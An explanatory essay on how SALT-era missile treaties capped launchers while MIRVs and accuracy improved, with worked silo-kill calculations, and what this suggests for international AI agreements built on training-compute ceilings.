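# Limits on numbers and races in quality: what missile treaties suggest about AI agreements

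## What separates a race in numbers from a race in quality?

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over long-range nuclear weapons. They began in November 1969 and produced an interim agreement in 1972 and a fuller treaty, SALT II, in 1979. Neither country ratified SALT II, but both kept to its terms until 1986. Both agreements mainly capped launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that fire missiles. During the same years, missiles became more accurate and carried more warheads, so a force of fixed size could destroy more targets.

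States in a quantitative arms race build more weapons, while those in a qualitative race try to build better ones. The political scientist Samuel Huntington drew this distinction in 1958. It matters for artificial intelligence because proposed international agreements would usually count chips or the computing operations used to make a model. If a better model is worth more than additional machines, such an agreement might limit the less important part of the competition and leave the rest unrestricted.

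### Launchers, missiles and warheads

The American Minuteman III is an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that burns for a few minutes and then coasts most of the way to a distant target. SALT II, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, sets the minimum range for an ICBM at 5,500 kilometres, roughly the shortest distance between the two countries' continental territories. The Minuteman III's launcher is an underground silo. Its warheads are the nuclear explosives it carries, each inside a re-entry vehicle, a casing that survives the fall through the atmosphere. One type of warhead, the W62, had a yield of 170 kilotons, the energy of 170,000 tons of TNT.

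Satellite photographs can show missile silos but not how many spare missiles are stored in a warehouse. The SALT II negotiators therefore defined normal deployment as one missile per launcher and banned systems for rapid reloading. Under those rules, counting silos gave a close estimate of the number of missiles ready to fire.

A count of missiles did not come close to a count of warheads, because one missile could carry several. The Minuteman III was the first missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow each warhead to be aimed at its own target. Older missiles with several warheads could only scatter them around a single aim point. A missile with MIRVs releases its warheads onto separate paths, so three warheads can threaten three silos.

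*Circular error probable* (CEP) measures a missile's accuracy. The US Defense Department's dictionary defines it as the radius of a circle within which half of a missile's projectiles should fall, so a smaller CEP means a more accurate missile. The Midgetman, a small American ICBM that never got past the prototype stage, had a CEP of 90 metres. If 100 Midgetman warheads were aimed at one silo, about 50 would land within 90 metres of it.

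### Training, weights and copies

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, has 671 billion of them. Training sets the weights. Computers run the model on examples, measure its errors, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. Developers often follow the main training run with post-training, a shorter round that improves particular skills.

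A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, used to create it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts the figure for DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10²⁴. According to the draft, 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, training DeepSeek-V3 would take 16 H100s almost six years, or 4,800 H100s about a week.

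Inference is the running of a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. It also needs computing power (inference compute), though a single answer takes a tiny fraction of what training took. Because the weights are only data, their owner can load them onto many machines and run many copies of the model at once. DeepSeek published its weights, so a hundred companies with enough hardware can each run a copy without repeating the training. A second Minuteman missile, by contrast, costs about as much to build as the first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, lists the release of trained weights as one respect in which the comparison with uranium fails, because it could undermine hardware-based controls.

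### One weapon, two kinds of limit

A countable limit is a treaty ceiling on units that inspectors or satellites can count, such as launchers, chips or computing operations. A qualitative limit is a treaty rule on what a weapon or system can do, or on the testing and research that improve it. *How to control?*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, gives an example of each. New START, which ran until February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which is a qualitative limit because it depends on a missile's range rather than the number built.

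The line between numbers and quality is less firm than the examples suggest. In *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*, a study for the US arms control agency, Gessert and Cover (1976) doubted that anyone could define a purely qualitative constraint. They pointed out that a ban on some improvement amounts to a ceiling of zero on the number of weapons that have it. Limits on numbers also depend on quality, since nobody can count "heavy missiles" without first deciding which qualities make a missile heavy.

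SALT II limited both the number of launchers and the number of warheads on each missile. Each Minuteman III silo counted towards a ceiling on launchers of MIRVed missiles. A separate rule froze the number of warheads on each existing type of ICBM at the most that its owner had already flight-tested, which for the Minuteman III was seven. The United States had never deployed it with more than three, and it undertook not to exceed three while the treaty lasted. A group of 100 silos would hold 300 warheads at three per missile and 700 at seven, but would look the same in satellite images.

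Negotiators later found a way to turn the quality into a count. Under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (US Department of State, *START Treaty*), each missile of a new type counted as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles its owner had flight-tested on that type. If a state had tested a type with ten, each missile of that type it deployed counted as ten toward its warhead limit.

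Most of the numerical limits proposed for AI are caps on computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name thresholds. The strictest would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the most permissive would allow a thousand times as much, 10²⁷. Two of the four also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second. A speed cap would slow secret training. Hardware running continuously at 10¹⁹ operations per second would need just over three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and at 10²⁰ it would need less than four months.

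Training DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much computing as the strictest of these ceilings allows, so a state bound by it could not train such a model again. A qualitative limit would instead restrict what a model can do. It might forbid any model that can break into a defended computer network unaided, however little computing was used to train it.

A ceiling on training compute is an unusual countable limit because it also restrains quality. The number of silos a state owns doesn't affect how well its missiles steer, whereas training compute is one of the main things that make a model good. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* attributes recent progress mainly to increased training compute. Limiting capabilities directly would have been its preferred approach, but compute was the available proxy, so it caps training operations to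 restrain quality. A ceiling on chips limits both quality and quantity, since the same chips can generally train one model or run many copies of another.

### The argument under test

The case for expecting an AI agreement to repeat the trouble with SALT runs as follows.

1. Treaties tend to limit what inspectors or satellites can count.
2. Competition moves to whatever the treaty leaves free.
3. Advantage in AI lies mainly in the quality of the model, and less in the number of copies or machines.
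4. Quality can rise while the count stays fixed.
5. A lead in quality could give its holder a decisive edge: a lead large and lasting enough for the holder to impose its will before the rival can catch up or respond.
6. An AI agreement therefore needs either limits on quality or stricter verification than nuclear treaties had.

Statement 6, the conclusion, loses its support if any of premises 2 to 5 is false. It depends less on premise 1. If premise 1 is false, an agreement might still need limits on quality, but negotiators would have a good record of writing them.

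Treaty texts are the natural evidence on premise 1, but they are mixed, since the first article of SALT II commits both sides to limit their arms "quantitatively and qualitatively". For AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends computing power as a metric that states can quantify and verify, but governments have so far not started with limits on computing power. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Bessent described no joint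 ceiling on chips or training. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, which satellites cannot count.

Premise 2 is a claim about cause, so dates and budgets matter. Quality has to have improved more, or sooner, than it would have without a ceiling. Gessert and Cover list three reasons that people commonly gave for the turn towards quality, none of which involves treaties: states can afford only so large a force, technology keeps offering improvements, and superior weapons win battles. The launcher ceilings also cannot have caused the invention of MIRVs, because the first successful test of the Minuteman III came in 1968, a year before the talks opened. *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, a National Academy of Sciences history, records that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara favoured MIRVs as the best way through future Soviet missile defences. The ceilings may still have affected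 how many MIRVs each side deployed.

The most direct test of premise 3 is to give two teams the same inference compute, with one running a few copies of a strong model and the other running many copies of a weaker one, and compare their work. The result may vary with the task and between civilian and military uses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* hypothesizes that the scale of computing tracks specific risks more closely in military applications than in AI generally. If research supported this, a ceiling on computing would limit more of what matters to a rival.

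For missiles, premise 4 is documented in the CEPs and warhead numbers of successive types. For AI, the quantity to measure is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that yield the same ability from less computing power. Researchers combine it with hardware in a measure called effective compute, which is the number of physical operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods relative to a base year. If methods become twice as efficient, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP does what once took 2×10²⁴, so the treaty ceiling has in effect doubled though its text is unchanged. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that this will make dangerous training possible with less and less computing, and adds that much of the danger will probably come from post-training and inference, which a ceiling on the main training run does not limit. How much the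 erosion matters depends on its speed, because diplomats can revise a ceiling that halves in strength over ten years but would struggle to keep up with one that halves every few months.

A side can lead in quality without having a decisive advantage. Gessert and Cover offer a useful scale for premise 5. The top level is improvements that threaten to give one side a decisive advantage, the next is improvements that the other side must match or counter, and the lowest is mere product improvements, which call for no major response. They argue that a development's place on the scale depends on the existing military balance, not on the technology itself. The relevant evidence is how long leaders have stayed ahead and how quickly diffusion, the spread of methods and abilities from leader to followers, has closed the gap. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, complicates this with a mathematical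 model of a pause in AI development. In the model, diffusion weakens as the follower catches up, because less is left to copy, so a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead would suggest.

Nuclear treaties did not share one standard of verification, so the conclusion also depends on which treaty is the baseline. SALT II relied on national technical means, which the National Academies' *Glossary* describes as intelligence methods that do not intrude on another country's sovereignty, such as satellite photography. The INF Treaty added on-site inspectors. How far an AI agreement would have to go beyond either treaty depends partly on what can be detected. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation that would reveal them, but it also cites a 2023 study by Baker, which argued that verification could become manageable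 if states focus on chips and prepare early.

It also depends on the response window, the time a state has to detect a rival's secret advance and answer it before the advantage is lost. In Gan's model, the window shrinks during a pause because computing power keeps growing. A state that secretly breaks the agreement therefore needs less time to reach the frozen frontier in the second year than in the first. In one worked example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. After that, monitoring good enough to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one of them.

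## What did SALT count, and what did it leave free?

Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming warheads. The Interim Agreement covered offensive missiles and was to last five years while negotiators worked on a fuller treaty. It froze the number of launchers but did not limit MIRVs, although American officials had argued since 1969 about whether to ban them.

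### The 1972 ceilings

Article I of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both sides from starting new fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. Accounts of the agreement often give its ICBM ceilings as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, but neither number appears in the text. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history on the FAS website, the figures describe the forces at the time, and the Soviet figure is an estimate that includes silos still under construction.

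The agreement does set numerical limits for submarines. Its protocol allowed the United States at most 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union 950 on 62. Each new launcher beyond 656 for the United States or 740 for the Soviet Union had to replace an old ICBM launcher or a launcher on an older submarine.

Adding the maximums together therefore gives the wrong total. The Defense Department's *SALT II*, an official history, lists the Soviet limits as 1,618 ICBMs and 950 submarine missiles, or 2,568 in all. But if the Soviet Union reached 950 by scrapping 210 old ICBMs, it would have 1,408 ICBMs left and a total of 2,358, exactly what it had in 1972. By the same arithmetic the American total stayed at 1,710. (The history also puts the American submarine ceiling at 744, where the protocol has 710.)

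Within these totals, Article IV let both sides modernise and replace their missiles. The two delegations agreed that silo dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The delegations never agreed on what made a missile heavy. The Americans read out their own definition, but it didn't bind the Soviet Union. The agreement didn't limit warheads, accuracy or throw weight, which is the load a missile can carry to its target. It also left out bombers and mobile ICBMs.

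### How MIRVs stayed out

President Lyndon Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965, according to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), a history based on American archives. The first flight test was on 16 August 1968. Johnson's officials had prepared to open negotiations that autumn, and their instructions allowed for a MIRV ban. Four days after the test, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, which delayed the talks until Nixon's presidency.

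In the spring of 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would soon lead the American delegation, made a proposal called "Stop-Where-We-Are". It would have frozen both countries' numbers of ICBM launchers and banned MIRVs, mobile ICBMs and missile defences. Smith argued that each side already had enough launchers to retaliate after an attack. A halt to Soviet missile defences would also remove the main justification for American MIRVs, which was to overwhelm those defences. His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could fit eight warheads to each of its largest missiles, the SS-9s, so that 400 of them would carry 3,200 warheads.

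At a White House meeting on 17 July 1969, chaired by Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, Smith said that if an agreement leaves some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". He added that the people who made such an agreement might fool themselves into thinking they had accomplished something. According to *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, he also thought a broad agreement would be easier to police, because the more weapons it restricted, the earlier signs of cheating would appear.

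That month Smith suggested a trade in which both sides would suspend MIRV tests if the Soviet Union stopped starting new missile launchers. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the offer to the defense secretary in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*. The Chiefs had already rejected any package with a MIRV ban. Time also mattered, because by June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more over the next year. When the talks opened in Helsinki in November, Nixon did not allow the American delegation to bring up MIRVs, and the Soviet delegates didn't raise them. Smith guessed that the Soviets expected Congress to force the Americans to speak first.

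Both governments finally made offers on MIRVs in Vienna in April 1970. The United States proposed to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspectors, but to allow production. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but to allow testing, with no inspectors.

Each offer suited the side that made it. American engineers had nearly finished their tests, so a test ban would mainly have stopped the Soviet Union, which had yet to begin. American factories could still have made and stored MIRVs. The Soviet plan would have made the Americans stop building while Soviet engineers caught up, and neither side could have checked the other's factories. The United States completed its tests that summer. After that, Kieninger writes, Moscow would no longer accept a ban on test flights alone.

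### What happened to the warhead count

Kissinger defended the outcome before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June 1972. He argued that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. He expected the American lead in warheads to last through the agreement's five years even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the 1,710 American launchers corresponded to about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 on the Soviet side. That is about three and a half warheads for each American launcher and one and a half for each Soviet one. The Soviet figure is puzzling because the Soviet Union had no MIRVs in 1972. Haig must have counted something besides one warhead per missile, perhaps the unguided clusters that Soviet engineers were developing,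 or bombs on aircraft.

Kissinger's staff saw how many warheads the United States could add under the freeze without new launchers. According to his office's *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which survive in an online transcription without an archive reference, the existing programme would put about 2,100 warheads on Minuteman missiles instead of 1,100. If the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs widely, the United States could add nearly 1,000 more by converting the remaining Minutemen. It could also put another 1,500 to 2,000 on submarines by accepting a shorter range.

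The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. According to Kieninger, its ICBM force grew by about 500 warheads a year. Most of the 1979 figures below come from data the two governments exchanged when they signed SALT II.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, late 1969 | 1,054 | about 1,000 |
| ICBM launchers, May 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618, including those under construction |
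| ICBM launchers, June 1979 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine launchers, May 1972 | 656 | 740, including those under construction |
| Submarine launchers, June 1979 | 656 | 950 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, late 1969 | 0 | 0 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, June 1979 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Warheads, June 1972 (Haig's figures) | about 5,900 | about 3,700 |
| Missile warheads around 1980 (estimates) | about 7,300 | about 3,000 more on ICBMs than in 1974 |

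The figures in the last row are rough estimates. The American estimate assumes three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman IIIs, ten on each of 496 MIRVed submarine missiles and one on everything else. The Soviet estimate is six years of growth at Kieninger's rate. Neither can be compared directly with Haig's totals, because it isn't clear what Haig included. The launcher figures are more reliable. The number of American launchers did not change in ten years, but more than 60 per cent of them came to hold MIRVed missiles.

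On these figures, Kissinger's forecast about warheads was probably correct. If Haig's 3,700 is a fair starting point and the Soviet Union added 500 warheads a year for three and a half years, it would have had about 5,500 when the agreement expired in October 1977. The United States already had 5,900 in 1972 and was still adding to them.

Kissinger had played down the size of Soviet missiles. *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, also from the State Department's Office of the Historian, records that American officials told the president the Soviet Union had a four-to-one advantage in ICBM throw weight. With MIRVs, the Soviet Union could turn that advantage into extra warheads. In April 1973, ten months after reassuring the Senate, Kissinger warned Nixon in a memorandum that unlimited deployment of MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage.

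### A mistake, a choice or the price of agreement?

Kieninger calls the failure to ban MIRVs a mistake. In his account, Nixon and Kissinger wanted to regain nuclear superiority, relied on a technical lead to do it, and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would follow. The Soviet MIRVs then undermined the détente the two men were trying to build.

American officials chose to leave MIRVs free. At a National Security Council meeting in June 1969, Smith argued that in ten years both countries would be worse off with MIRVs. Nixon dismissed Stop-Where-We-Are as "a gimmick" that might be useful as propaganda. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, and Wheeler both opposed a ban because it would limit the number of targets American missiles could hit, according to *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian. Kissinger had told Nixon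 in May that a ban would leave fewer warheads to answer a Soviet first strike, according to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001). In October Nixon told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue on which he really wanted to hold the line.

Missile defence provides further evidence that the choice was deliberate. If MIRVs had been needed only to get through Soviet defences, a ban on defences would have made them unnecessary. Nixon's advisers understood this, and Kieninger argues that it was one reason the White House resisted a complete ban. In July 1970 Packard wrote to Kissinger that MIRVs would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviet Union kept a missile defence around Moscow. The ABM Treaty then capped Soviet defences at two sites, and the American MIRV programme went ahead anyway.

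The White House gave a different explanation in 1972. According to its briefing notes, the United States tried to limit MIRVs and the Soviet Union in effect refused. The Americans also had little to trade, according to the notes, because MIRVs were the only offensive programme they had under way, whereas the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and, by FAS's count, some 200 ICBMs. Kissinger's staff argued that the agreement should be compared with having none, in which case the Soviet Union could have had more than 1,000 submarine missiles within five years.

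The American demand for inspection had a real technical basis. At the July 1969 meeting, the CIA's representative reported general agreement that the United States could not verify a ban on MIRV deployment by its own means. Satellites and radar could probably have monitored a ban on testing, however. In 1970 an advisory committee under the lawyer and former diplomat John McCloy, along with Kissinger's own scientific advisers, concluded that American intelligence could safely monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors. The Soviet Union had resisted inspectors for years, and Kieninger believes that Nixon and Kissinger insisted on them because they knew Moscow would say no.

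It is unknown whether Moscow would have accepted a MIRV ban in 1969. Smith had heard that Soviet officials thought a ban on MIRV tests could come quickly, but he discounted this as chatter from junior people, and Nixon never let him explore the possibility. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, Spiers (1970) of the State Department argued that a MIRV ban with very low levels of missile defence would serve American security best, and that the delegation should fully explore the Soviet position. The claim that Moscow would agree only if MIRVs were left unrestricted is therefore weak for 1969, when a ban would have disadvantaged the Soviet Union least. It is stronger for 1972, when the Americans had finished testing and a ban on further tests would have preserved their lead.

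Nixon would have had to overrule the Joint Chiefs to offer a serious ban, and he had little reason to try. According to a Cornell University Press biography of Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal before the 1972 election and cared little about its details.

Leaving MIRVs unlimited is best described as a deliberate choice that rested on a poor forecast. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could build MIRVs, because Smith's agency had told them how many warheads to expect. They were wrong to think that a lead in warheads would make up for the Soviets' larger missiles. How much harm followed is less certain. Pentagon officials feared for the Minuteman silos, but the Air Force considered the danger grossly overdrawn, according to the Defense Department's history. National Security Council staff thought American submarines would deter a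 first strike even if the silos became vulnerable.

The evidence only partly supports Smith's warning about permitted channels, because both countries were moving towards MIRVs before there was an agreement to circumvent. The number of American launchers had not changed since 1967, five years before any ceiling, and the CIA saw the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme in June 1969.

The agreement did become an argument for spending on what it left free. Kissinger's staff suggested that Congress could help by strongly supporting a new missile submarine and a new bomber. Senator Henry Jackson, who thought the agreement too generous to the Soviet Union, expected it to produce "an accelerated technological arms race", according to a note from the State Department's Office of the Historian. So the freeze may have added to a race in quality that was already under way.

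### From launchers to warheads

American negotiators tried to limit MIRVs once the Soviet Union was close to having its own. In May 1973 Kissinger asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles. This would have left only the United States with such weapons, and Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately said the American position was so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it. The United States had little to offer in exchange. In his April 1973 warning to Nixon, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger considered stopping at 350 Minutemen with MIRVs instead of the planned 550, and at 416 Poseidon submarine missiles instead of 496. By 1979 the United States had the full 550 Minutemen with MIRVs and 496 Poseidons.

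The American advantage was also losing its value in negotiation. According to Kissinger's account in *The Detente Dilemma*, Brezhnev was willing in March 1974 to let the United States have 1,100 MIRVed missiles against 1,000 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger asked for a wider gap. Eight months later, in Vladivostok, President Gerald Ford accepted equal numbers. Each side could have up to 2,400 delivery vehicles (ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers) and could put MIRVs on up to 1,320 of them.

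The Vladivostok ceilings were the first to restrict a particular quality, but they were high. Doty (1975), in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, objected that both countries could go on deploying most of the weapons they had planned, and that the limits would constrain them only afterwards. Doty still saw some value in the deal because it settled several disputes that had blocked earlier progress.

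SALT II was somewhat tighter. Its overall ceiling was 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981. The limit of 1,320 now also covered bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Within that limit, no more than 1,200 ballistic missiles could have MIRVs, and no more than 820 of those could be ICBMs. The data of June 1979 support Doty's objection. The United States had 550 ICBMs with MIRVs and the Soviet Union had 608, so the Soviet Union could have added 212. The overall ceiling would have had more effect, because the Soviet Union had 2,504 missiles and bombers and would have had to give up 254 if both countries had ratified the treaty.

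The two countries did not adopt an overall ceiling on warheads until 1991, when the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty limited each to 6,000 under agreed counting rules. New START later lowered that ceiling. When New START expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia lost their last treaty limits on long-range nuclear launchers and warheads.

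## How much did accuracy and extra warheads add to a fixed number of launchers?

A missile silo is a small, hard target. American analysts generally assumed that a Minuteman silo could withstand a blast pressure of 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi), about 136 times atmospheric pressure. A half-megaton warhead produces that pressure only within about 300 metres (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983, *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*). A silo would therefore survive if the warhead missed by a kilometre, an error that would make little difference to an attack on a city. The number of silos a missile force could destroy depended heavily on accuracy, which the SALT ceilings did not limit.

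### One warhead against one silo

The usual calculation assumes that a warhead destroys any silo within a fixed lethal radius, R, and does no harm to silos beyond it. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, derives the chance of destroying a target from the way warheads scatter around it.

Suppose that the errors in range and direction are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on the silo, with standard deviation σ. The probability of missing by more than a distance r is then e^(−r²/2σ²). Half of all warheads miss by more than the CEP, so this expression equals 0.5 when r equals the CEP. It follows that the probability of missing by more than r is 0.5^((r/CEP)²). The silo survives if the warhead misses by more than R, so:

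kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

A warhead whose lethal radius equals its CEP has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo. The chance is 16 per cent if the radius is half the CEP and 94 per cent if it is twice the CEP.

A bigger explosion also helps, but much less than better accuracy. Blast spreads through a volume, so the lethal radius grows with the cube root of the yield, and doubling the radius takes eight times the yield. Halving the CEP has the same effect on the ratio of lethal radius to CEP, so doubling a warhead's accuracy improves its chance of destroying a silo as much as multiplying its yield by eight.

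In an example from the Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978), a one-megaton warhead with a CEP of 370 metres had less than a 50 per cent chance of destroying a 2,000 psi silo, while one with a CEP of 180 metres had almost a 90 per cent chance. Yield still mattered, since a 20-kiloton warhead with the same 180-metre CEP had less than a 20 per cent chance. With much greater accuracy, conventional explosives may be enough. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, applies the same kind of calculation to them.

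### A thousand launchers

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missile silos and a treaty fixes that number. Every missile works, and the warheads do not interfere with one another. At first each missile carries one warhead, with a lethal radius half its CEP. A country that fires all 1,000 missiles destroys about 159 of its rival's silos.

Its engineers then double the ratio of lethal radius to CEP and put three warheads on each missile. Three warheads are now aimed at each silo, and each warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying it, so the silo has a one in eight chance of surviving. The same 1,000 launchers destroy about 875 silos.

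| Silos destroyed, out of 1,000 | Lethal radius half the CEP | Lethal radius equal to the CEP |
|---|---|---|
| One warhead at each silo | 159 | 500 |
| Three warheads at each silo | 405 | 875 |

To destroy 875 silos with the original missiles, the attacker would need to fire 12 at each silo, which would take 12,000 launchers.

The improvement also changes how many missiles each side has left after an attack. With the original missiles, the attacker fires all 1,000 and its rival still has 841. The Congressional Budget Office called this kind of attack self-disarming. With the new missiles, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo by firing only 667 missiles. That destroys 750 silos, leaving the attacker with 333 missiles and its rival with 250.

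The example overstates the attacker's advantage in two ways. When a missile carries three warheads, each usually has to be smaller than a single warhead would be, so accuracy must more than double to double the ratio. The third warhead at each silo would also add less than it does in the table, because nuclear explosions can destroy or deflect warheads that arrive later, an effect known as fratricide. A warhead re-enters the atmosphere at about six kilometres per second, so hitting a piece of debris weighing a few grams would probably destroy it. If the attacker waits for the debris to fall, the defender has time to launch its surviving missiles. According to the Congressional Budget Office, most analysts thought that no more than two warheads could explode near each silo.

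### Soviet and American missiles

The best figures for Soviet missiles became available long after the SALT agreements. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, took them from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. The American figures below come from the Congressional Budget Office. The last two columns show the formula's results for a 2,000 psi silo, based on Bunn and Tsipis's lethal radius of 300 metres for a 550-kiloton warhead, adjusted for yield. These results assume that every missile works and that each warhead is aimed at a different silo.

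| Missile | In service | Warheads | CEP | Kill probability per warhead | Silos destroyed per missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-11 (UR-100K) | 1971–1991 | 1 × 1 megaton | 960 m | 10% | 0.1 |
| SS-19 (UR-100N) | 1975–1983 | 6 × 400 kilotons | 650 m | 11% | 0.7 |
| Improved SS-19 (UR-100NUTTH) | from 1979 | 6 × 400 kilotons | 350–430 m | 24–34% | 1.4–2.0 |
| Improved SS-18 (R-36MUTTH) | from 1979 | 10 × 500 kilotons | 370 m | 35% | 3.5 |
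| Last SS-18 (R-36M2) | from 1988 | 10 × 800 kilotons | 220 m | 81% | 8.1 |
| Minuteman II | in 1978 | 1 × 1 megaton | 550 m | 27% | 0.3 |
| Minuteman III | in 1978 | 3 × 170 kilotons | 210 m | 47% | 1.4 |

When a missile can destroy more than one silo on average, an attacker can destroy more missiles than it uses. The first SS-19 carried six warheads but fell short of that threshold. The improved version had the same number of warheads and the same yield, and passed it solely because it was more accurate. The Minuteman III also passed it, with warheads about a sixth as powerful as the Minuteman II's.

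None of these accuracies is certain. Soviet documents recorded a missile's maximum error, which Podvig divided by 2.3 to estimate the CEP. The improved missiles flew about 6,300 kilometres in tests, but would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000 to hit American silos. Podvig lacked the details to adjust for the difference. The American figures came from the press and technical journals, because the official ones were secret. The lethal radius is also an estimate, since nobody has ever tested a silo by exploding a nuclear weapon near it.

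### The window of vulnerability

By the mid-1970s, some American strategists feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy the Minuteman force in its silos. Lambeth (1975), in *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat*, thought the Soviet Union was already close to being able to do so and might eventually have 7,800 warheads within the Vladivostok ceilings. Paul Nitze, who had left the SALT delegation, became the best-known advocate of this view. In December 1978 he warned that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy 90 per cent of American ICBMs with a third of its MIRVed ICBMs. New American missiles would not arrive until the mid to late 1980s, so there would be a "window of vulnerability" of several years.

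According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of a biography, Nitze worried most about the choice a president would face after a Soviet attack that hit the missile silos but spared the cities. The president could still use submarines and bombers to destroy Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would then destroy American cities. The president might surrender instead. Nitze considered this very unlikely, but thought the mere possibility would make Soviet leaders bolder, because they would expect the United States to back down in a crisis.

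General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the SALT II talks, gave a more technical reason in a later interview. The Soviet Union had about 6,000 ICBM warheads to America's 2,000. This had not seemed important while American missiles were more accurate, but Rowny believed the Soviets had caught up in accuracy.

Rowny's warhead figure is close to the 6,200 to 6,500 that Soviet planners wanted by the early 1980s. The archives don't support the claim about accuracy. American intelligence thought the improved Soviet missiles had a CEP of 220 to 280 metres, but Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400. For a 550-kiloton warhead, raising the CEP from 250 to 370 metres lowers the chance of destroying a silo from 63 to 37 per cent. In 1985, Podvig notes, American intelligence raised its estimate of the SS-19's CEP from about 220 metres to about 390.

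According to an intelligence estimate for 1981, the Soviet Union could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of Minuteman silos by aiming two warheads at each. When Podvig repeated the calculation with the archival figures, the Soviet force barely reached that level in 1991. Some of the model's assumptions favoured the attacker: there was no fratricide, 85 per cent of missiles worked, and silos failed at 1,500 psi. Podvig cautions, though, that simple models tend, if anything, to understate what an attacker could do.

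Some analysts doubted Nitze's figures at the time. In 1978 the Congressional Budget Office simulated an attack by 264 SS-18s, each with eight warheads, on all 1,054 American ICBM silos. The attack destroyed about 55 per cent of the silos with a CEP of 370 metres, and about 40 per cent with a CEP of 460 metres. The 370-metre figure was about right for the improved SS-18, but the agency assumed warheads of 1.5 megatons, three times their real yield. Even so, the simulation shows how much MIRVs could add to a fixed force, because 264 missiles were less than a fifth of the Soviet total.

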